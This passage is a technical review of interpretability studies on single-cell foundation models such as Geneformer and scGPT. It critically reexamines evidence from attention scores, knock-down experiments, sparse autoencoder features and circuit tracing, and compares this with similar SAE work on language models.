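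### Checking the scores against knock-down experiments

Kendiukhov also used an answer key that doesn't come from the literature. In a large published experiment, biologists turned down 2,024 genes one at a time in K562 cells and measured how the activity of other genes changed. For each of these knock-downs, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by their attention score with the knocked-down gene, then calculated the AUROC for finding the genes that changed. The same test covered correlation and three simple statistics that describe one gene at a time:

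| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Variance of a gene's activity | 0.88 |
| Average activity | 0.84 |
| Share of cells with no detected activity | 0.81 |
| Attention, layer 13 | 0.70 |
| Correlation | 0.70 |

The simple statistics rank the genes in the same order whichever gene the biologists knocked down, so they contain no information about specific links. They do well because some genes change in many experiments. Kendiukhov tested these statistics on 151 knock-downs and attention on 280. Correlation scored 0.70 on both sets, so the difference in coverage is unlikely to explain the gap between the statistics and attention.

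Kendiukhov tested whether attention adds information that the three simple statistics lack. He trained a model that used only the statistics to predict which genes would change, and it reached an AUROC of 0.895 on knock-downs it hadn't seen. Adding attention lowered the AUROC by 0.0004.

In a matched comparison, Kendiukhov paired each gene that changed with up to five unchanged genes that had similar average activity, variance and share of cells in which they were inactive. A method can't do well on this set just by favouring variable genes. Attention's AUROC fell to 0.61 and correlation's to 0.57. Adding attention to the simple statistics again made no difference.

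The 0.61 suggests that attention retains some information about specific links, yet attention added nothing to the combined model. The results may differ because the 0.61 is an average over rankings within each knock-down, while the combined model pools all the knock-downs. If attention scores are generally higher for some knocked-down genes than for others, pooling could hide a modest ability to rank genes within each knock-down.

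Knock-down effects also differ from direct regulation. If gene A regulates B and B regulates C, turning down A can change C. Suppose a knock-down changes 56 of 1,999 genes, about the average here, and only 10 of the 56 are direct targets. A perfect map of direct regulation would rank those 10 first but couldn't separate the other 46 from the unchanged genes. Its AUROC would be 0.59, far below that of variance. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether attention predicts knock-down effects but a poor test of whether it identifies direct targets. Kendiukhov acknowledges having no positive control to show that these tests could detect known regulatory links in realistic data.

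### Removing the heads that best match TRRUST

If some of Geneformer's attention heads specialise in gene regulation, removing them should make the knock-down predictions worse. Kendiukhov ranked all 324 heads by how well their attention recovered TRRUST pairs, set groups of them to zero and recalculated the AUROC of the predictions, which was 0.704 with every head in place.

| Heads removed | Best matches to TRRUST | Random heads |
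|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.704 | 0.701 |
| 20 | 0.703 | 0.697 |
| 50 | 0.701 | 0.704 |

Removing the heads that best matched TRRUST had no significant effect, while removing 20 random heads lowered the score slightly but significantly. Kendiukhov concluded that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones. But removing 50 random heads had no effect, so the drop with 20 may depend on which heads were in that sample.

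The test may also have been unable to detect any effect from many of the heads. The baseline of 0.704 is the score of attention in layer 13, which suggests that Kendiukhov calculated every score in the table from that layer. Changes to later layers can't affect attention in layer 13, because the model computes it first. This would explain why neither removing all 18 heads in layer 14 nor switching off the MLP in layer 15 changed the score at all. The match with TRRUST is strongest in layers 15 and 16, so many of the "regulatory" heads are probably too late in the network to affect the score.

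Kendiukhov found that replacing the attention of ten TRRUST-matched heads with uniform attention changed the model's output 23 times as much as doing the same to ten random heads. Measuring how this replacement affects the model's predictions about knock-downs would better test whether the heads matter.

### How the choice of genes changes the comparison

Kendiukhov repeated the knock-down test in RPE1 cells, which come from the retina. Attention scored higher than correlation there (0.75 against 0.66). Part of the difference from K562 comes from the choice of layer, since the RPE1 result is for layer 15 and the K562 result is for layer 13. In layer 15, attention scored higher than correlation by 0.04 in K562 and 0.09 in RPE1. In another K562 experiment, where biologists turned genes up instead of down, attention scored lower than correlation (0.55 against 0.65).

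The two cell types also differed in which genes the methods had to rank. For K562, Kendiukhov used the 2,000 genes whose activity varied most. The RPE1 set had 3,309 genes because it included every knocked-down gene, even if its activity hardly varied. To match the protocols, Kendiukhov cut the RPE1 set to its 2,000 most variable genes, which left 418 knock-downs to test.

| Knock-downs in RPE1 cells | Genes in the set | Attention | Correlation | Attention's lead |
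|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,167 | 3,309 | 0.75 | 0.66 | +0.09 |
| The 418 | 3,309 | 0.70 | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| The 418 | 2,000 | 0.76 | 0.59 | +0.17 |

The middle row appears to cover the same 418 knock-downs as the last row, since Kendiukhov compared the two with a paired test. For these knock-downs, correlation did slightly better on the larger set and much worse on the smaller one. Both methods scored every gene in both sets, so their coverage was equal. Even when methods are compared only on shared components, then, their ranking can depend on which components they share.

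Kendiukhov's explanation is that correlation benefits from having more co-expressed genes to rank. The larger set may also contain more easy negatives, such as genes whose activity hardly varies. These genes tend to correlate weakly with other genes and may rarely show a clear change, so correlation would correctly rank them low. Removing them would take away that advantage.

The 418 knocked-down genes in the matched set are the most variable ones and may not represent the rest. Kendiukhov also reused attention scores from the run with 3,309 genes, although a gene's attention depends on which other genes are in the input.

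Attention seems to outscore correlation in RPE1 cells mainly because it reflects the properties of individual genes more closely, so its lead doesn't show that it captures regulation better. Variance scored 0.87 there, and adding attention to the simple statistics raised the AUROC by only 0.0001. When Kendiukhov matched changed and unchanged genes as before, attention scored 0.57 and correlation 0.56.

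### Regulatory information in SAE features

Attention is only one part of what these models compute. In the companion study *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained SAEs on every layer of both models and obtained 82,525 features from Geneformer and 24,527 from scGPT. Kendiukhov then took the 20 genes that activated each feature most strongly and checked whether any gene group in five databases, including TRRUST, contained unusually many of them. About 52% of the Geneformer features and 31% of the scGPT features matched at least one group, such as genes involved in cell division. Features without a match may be meaningless, or they may represent biology that the databases don't cover.

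The study then tested whether Geneformer's features respond to knock-downs in a way that reflects regulation. It compared feature activity in normal K562 cells with activity in cells where biologists had turned down one of 100 genes. At least one feature changed in 92 cases. Forty-eight of the genes were transcription factors in TRRUST, but the features that changed matched the factor's listed targets for only three of these (6%).

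To check whether the SAEs were the problem, Kendiukhov trained new ones on a mixture of K562 cells and cells from other tissues. Five of the 48 factors passed this time, but none of the original three did, which looks more like chance than an improvement. Kendiukhov concluded that the limitation lies in Geneformer itself.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The control changed the SAE's training data but used the same incomplete list of targets. If a feature responded to real targets that TRRUST omits, the factor would fail the test with either SAE. Only about 2.5 features changed per knock-down on average, so there were also few chances to find a match. Kendiukhov does list TRRUST's incompleteness among the study's limitations.

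### A synthetic network with a complete list

In *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) avoided the gaps in databases by simulating cells from an artificial network of 128 genes in which they knew every regulatory link. They trained a version of scGPT on these cells and had it predict the effects of changing each gene. Instead of attention, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the whole model and divides a prediction among the inputs.

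For each altered gene, they measured how much its activity contributed to the prediction for every other gene. They compared these scores with the true network and with 999 rewired versions that kept each gene's number of incoming and outgoing links. The scores matched the true network modestly better than any rewired version (p = 0.001). The scores didn't show whether one gene raised or lowered another's activity.

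The researchers then simulated an incomplete list. For each altered gene, they used as the answer key only the direct targets among the six other genes that changed most. The scores still did better than two simple random controls, but no longer did significantly better on the real links than on the rewired networks. They were higher for genes that changed a lot, but did not separate direct targets from the rest. An evaluator with only the shorter list would have missed a signal that was detectable with the complete one.

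This supports Kendiukhov's use of a degree-preserving null model, since the simpler controls would have given a misleadingly positive result. It also means failing to beat that null model on a sparse list such as TRRUST is weak evidence that a model has learned no regulation. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues don't contradict Kendiukhov's results for Geneformer, because they trained their model directly on simulated perturbations and examined it with a different method.

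They cite a version of the attention study that appeared in *BMC Genomics* in July 2026. Its new title is narrower than the preprint's and states that attention scores add nothing to gene-level features when predicting which genes a perturbation will affect. Kendiukhov is the sole author of both the attention study and its SAE companion, and other researchers have not yet repeated the full set of tests.

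## Tracing every feature instead of the annotated ones

Gene databases can also bias a study before any results are scored, if a researcher uses them to choose which features to examine. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) traced how SAE features in Geneformer affect features in later layers. It covered the 30 features with the richest database annotations at each of four layers. Later the same month, Kendiukhov released *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, which traced all 4,065 features at layer 5 that were active at one in 1,000 gene positions or more.

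The exhaustive study found 1,393,850 effects of one feature on another, which it calls edges, compared with 52,116 in the selective study. Of the 20 features with the most edges, 8 had no annotation. Kendiukhov concluded that choosing annotated features had given a systematically misleading picture of the model. Both studies used the same model, method and type of SAE, so comparing them is a good test of how a selection rule affects results.

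### How the tracing works

1. Run Geneformer on a cell and save the activity at every layer.
2. Use the SAE to express the activity at layer 5 as a combination of features, and set one feature to zero. Leave everything else unchanged, including the part of the activity that the SAE fails to capture.
3. Run the remaining layers on the altered activity.
4. Use the SAEs of the later layers to convert both the original and the altered activity into features, and calculate how much each feature changed.
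5. Repeat this for many cells and standardise the change in each later feature:

d = average change / standard deviation of the change across cells

6. Count an edge if d is above 0.5 or below −0.5 and the feature changed in the same direction in more than 70% of cells.

If ablating a feature lowers a later feature's activity by 0.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, then d is −1.2, which is large enough for an edge. A fall of 0.006 with a standard deviation of 0.005 also gives −1.2. The number of edges therefore measures how many later features respond consistently, but not how strongly they respond or whether the model's output changes.

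### Are the unannotated features more connected?

Most features at layer 5 have a few hundred edges (the median is 284). A few hubs have many more, with 72 features (1.8%) above 1,000 and the top feature at 2,138. Eight of the 20 features with the most edges have no annotation, which Kendiukhov treats as evidence of annotation bias.

But 46.2% of all 4,065 features lack an annotation, so 20 features chosen at random would include about nine unannotated ones on average, and eight or more 78% of the time. The eight unannotated hubs in the top 20 are therefore no more than chance would produce. The exhaustive study reports that annotation doesn't predict how connected a feature is, although its conclusion describes the network as dominated by unannotated hubs.

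Choosing only annotated features misses 8 of the 20 biggest hubs, but it misses a similar share of features of every kind. The small sample size matters more than the selection rule. A random sample of 30 features would include any of the top 20 hubs only about 14% of the time.

If annotated and unannotated features have similar numbers of edges, tracing only the annotated ones still gives roughly the right average.

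### Results that depend on the annotations

Selecting features by annotation can distort a result more when the result itself depends on the annotations. In the selective study, 53% of the edges between annotated features joined two that shared at least one database term. Kendiukhov considered this far above chance but did not measure the chance rate.

The 53% rate could be high because the study chose the source features for their many annotations. One of them shared 142 terms with a single later feature, whereas annotated features at layer 5 have about 7.5 terms on average. If a source feature had a tenth of all the terms in use and a later feature had seven terms chosen at random, they would share at least one term 52% of the time, even if the edge between them had nothing to do with biology. Shuffling the later features among the edges would show how much of the 53% comes from chance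 overlap.

The SAE atlas has a related limitation. For 50 richly annotated features at layer 11, Kendiukhov compared how much ablating each feature changed the model's output for genes that matched its annotation and for other genes. The change was larger for matching genes, by a median factor of 2.36, which suggests that the annotations often describe what the features do. This test can't be applied to unannotated features, because they have no matching genes.

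In the atlas, at least 95% of unannotated features were active together with annotated features in the same large groups. But each layer has only 6 to 12 such groups, which cover nearly all its features, so this is weak evidence that unannotated features are meaningful.

An annotation doesn't mean that researchers understand a feature. The fifth-largest hub is labelled "Herpes simplex infection", although the cells came from a leukaemia cell line. The label may reflect genes that the herpes pathway shares with more general cell functions.

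### Reworking the edge counts

The exhaustive study reports an average of 343 edges per feature and gives 1,737, about five times as many, for the richly annotated features in the selective study. These averages aren't directly comparable, because the selective study measured effects in all 12 later layers and the exhaustive study measured them in only 3. Per layer, the average is 145 edges per feature in the selective study and 114 in the exhaustive study.

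The figure of 1,737 also appears to be a mistake. It comes from dividing 52,116 edges by 30 features, but the selective study reports that total for 120 features at four layers. Its breakdown by layer gives 41,684 edges for the 30 features at layer 5, or 1,389 each. (The breakdown adds up to 164,872 edges over the four layers, and the paper doesn't explain why this differs from 52,116.) With the layer 5 figures, the difference almost disappears:

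| | Selective study, layer 5 | Exhaustive study |
|---|---|---|
| Features ablated | 30 | 4,065 |
| Later layers measured | 12 | 3 |
| Cells per feature | 200 | 20 |
| Edges | 41,684 | 1,393,850 |
| Edges per feature | 1,389 | 343 |
| Edges per feature and layer | 116 | 114 |
| Edges per feature at layer 6 | 191 | 171 |
| Edges per feature at layer 17 | 62 | 63 |

The exhaustive study examined about 34 times as many feature-layer combinations and found about 33 times as many edges, so its larger total comes almost entirely from its larger coverage.

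Averages over different sets of layers are still only roughly comparable, because effects fade with distance. The last two rows use layers that both studies measured. The annotated features had 12% more edges than the average feature at layer 6 and about the same number at layer 17.

### Twenty cells or two hundred

The different numbers of cells make even the same-layer comparison uncertain. The exhaustive study used only 20 cells and counted an edge when the effect size d passed a fixed cutoff. Using fewer cells makes d noisier, which can push a later feature above or below the cutoff. Most later features are below it, so the noise probably adds more edges than it removes. Kendiukhov suggests that using so few cells may have lowered the edge count by making small effects harder to detect, but this would be true only if the study had used a significance test.

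If a later feature's change varied randomly around zero from cell to cell, d would be above 0.5 or below −0.5 about 4% of the time with 20 cells, and almost never with 200. The requirement that 70% of cells change in the same direction removes some of these false edges. But the three later layers have about 13,800 features in total, so even a 1% false positive rate would add about 138 edges to a feature's count, which averages 343. Repeating the tracing on another 20 cells would show how many edges are stable.

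### What a fair comparison would need

Testing whether annotated features have more edges requires tracing annotated and unannotated features on the same cells and measuring the same later layers. The exhaustive study already did this. Its 4,065 features should include the 30 from the selective study, provided they were active often enough. A researcher could then compare the edge counts of those 30 with those of the other 4,035, using only the exhaustive study's results.

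The selective study would be useful for checking how the number of cells affects the count, by comparing the same 30 features in both studies at layers 6, 11 and 17.

Neither paper reports the counts needed for these comparisons. Kendiukhov says the exhaustive study's circuit graphs are in a public repository, so the first comparison should be possible without new experiments. Matching the cells between the two studies would require a new experiment, because the method keeps running averages and doesn't save results for individual cells. Ablating 30 features in each of 20 cells would take 600 runs, or about eight minutes at the exhaustive study's speed.

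### The cost of tracing everything

The exhaustive study took 17.7 hours on a laptop instead of an estimated 20 days because it ran the unaltered model only once on each cell and reused the results for every feature. With 200 cells per feature, the same tracing would take more than a week.

Even this study left out parts of layer 5. About 500 features were active too rarely to meet its threshold, and the SAE captures only 85% of the variance in the layer's activity. The study also covered only one source layer and one cell type. In the selective study, features averaged 236 edges from layer 0 to layer 5 with leukaemia cells, but 75 with a mixture of immune, kidney and lung cells.

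Tracing features one at a time can also miss features that act as backups for each other, as the IOI researchers found with backup name movers. The 4,065 features form about 8.3 million pairs. Ablating every pair in 20 cells would take around four years at the same speed.

Kendiukhov instead ablated eight groups of three features, again choosing features with related annotations. The effect of ablating features together, measured by d, was about 0.74 times the sum of their individual effects for pairs and 0.59 times for groups of three. Kendiukhov interpreted this as redundancy.

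However, standardised effects don't add up this way. Suppose three features have equal effects that vary independently between cells, and ablating all three changes a later feature by exactly the sum of the separate changes. The average change is three times as large, but the standard deviation is only √3 times as large. The ratio is therefore √3/3, or 0.58, even with no redundancy. For pairs it is 0.71. If the exhaustive study calculated d as the selective study did, its ratios are close to what completely separate effects would produce. The unstandardised changes would test redundancy better.

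### Labelled and unlabelled features in language models

Language models have far more features to trace. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used SAEs with 425,984 features in Gemma-2-2B, which is small by current standards. For each example, it compared the model's activity on an original and an altered input, and between 10,700 and 31,100 features received a nonzero attribution score, an estimate of their effect. The rest scored zero because their activity was the same on both inputs. As with any patching experiment, this doesn't show that they are irrelevant.

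Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, found a way to cover every feature with less computation. They used the model's weights to calculate which words each feature makes more likely, without running the model on any text. They called a feature semantic if its top words were closely related, such as "freezer", "ice" and "cold". On average, 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B met this standard. The share depends on cutoffs they chose, but a study restricted to semantic features would leave out most of the SAE's features.

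Liu and Deng also ablated 100 semantic features per layer in two language models and compared each with a non-semantic feature of matched strength at the same position in the text. The semantic feature had a larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. But they measured the effect on the word most closely tied to the semantic feature, which favours that feature. The non-semantic features could have had large effects elsewhere, such as on attention patterns. Counting how many later features change, as Kendiukhov did, might give a different result.

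Matching features by activity also matters for interpreting hubs, because a feature that is active at many positions has more opportunities to affect later layers. Some of Geneformer's hubs may simply be active more often than other features. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) compared the effect of ablating features selected for their role in a task with that of ablating 20 random sets of the same size and similar activity. The selected features lowered accuracy more than the average random set in all 12 combinations of task and SAE type. A similar comparison between Geneformer's hubs and equally active features would show whether the hubs' edge counts are unusual for their level of activity.

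Even a complete trace describes only one SAE's features. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, analysed 3.9 million features from six language models and three families of SAEs. They ablated features that respond to only one token, so each feature had a clear expected effect. The model's score for that token fell in 178 of the 208 combinations of layer and setup. But the results differed greatly between SAE families. With LlamaScope, the token returned to within twice its original rank at least 96% of the time, which suggests that other features could largely compensate for the loss.

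The choice of SAE also affected the edge counts in Geneformer. When Kendiukhov used SAEs trained on more tissues, with the same model and cells, the number of edges per feature rose by 18% to 21% for most pairs of layers.
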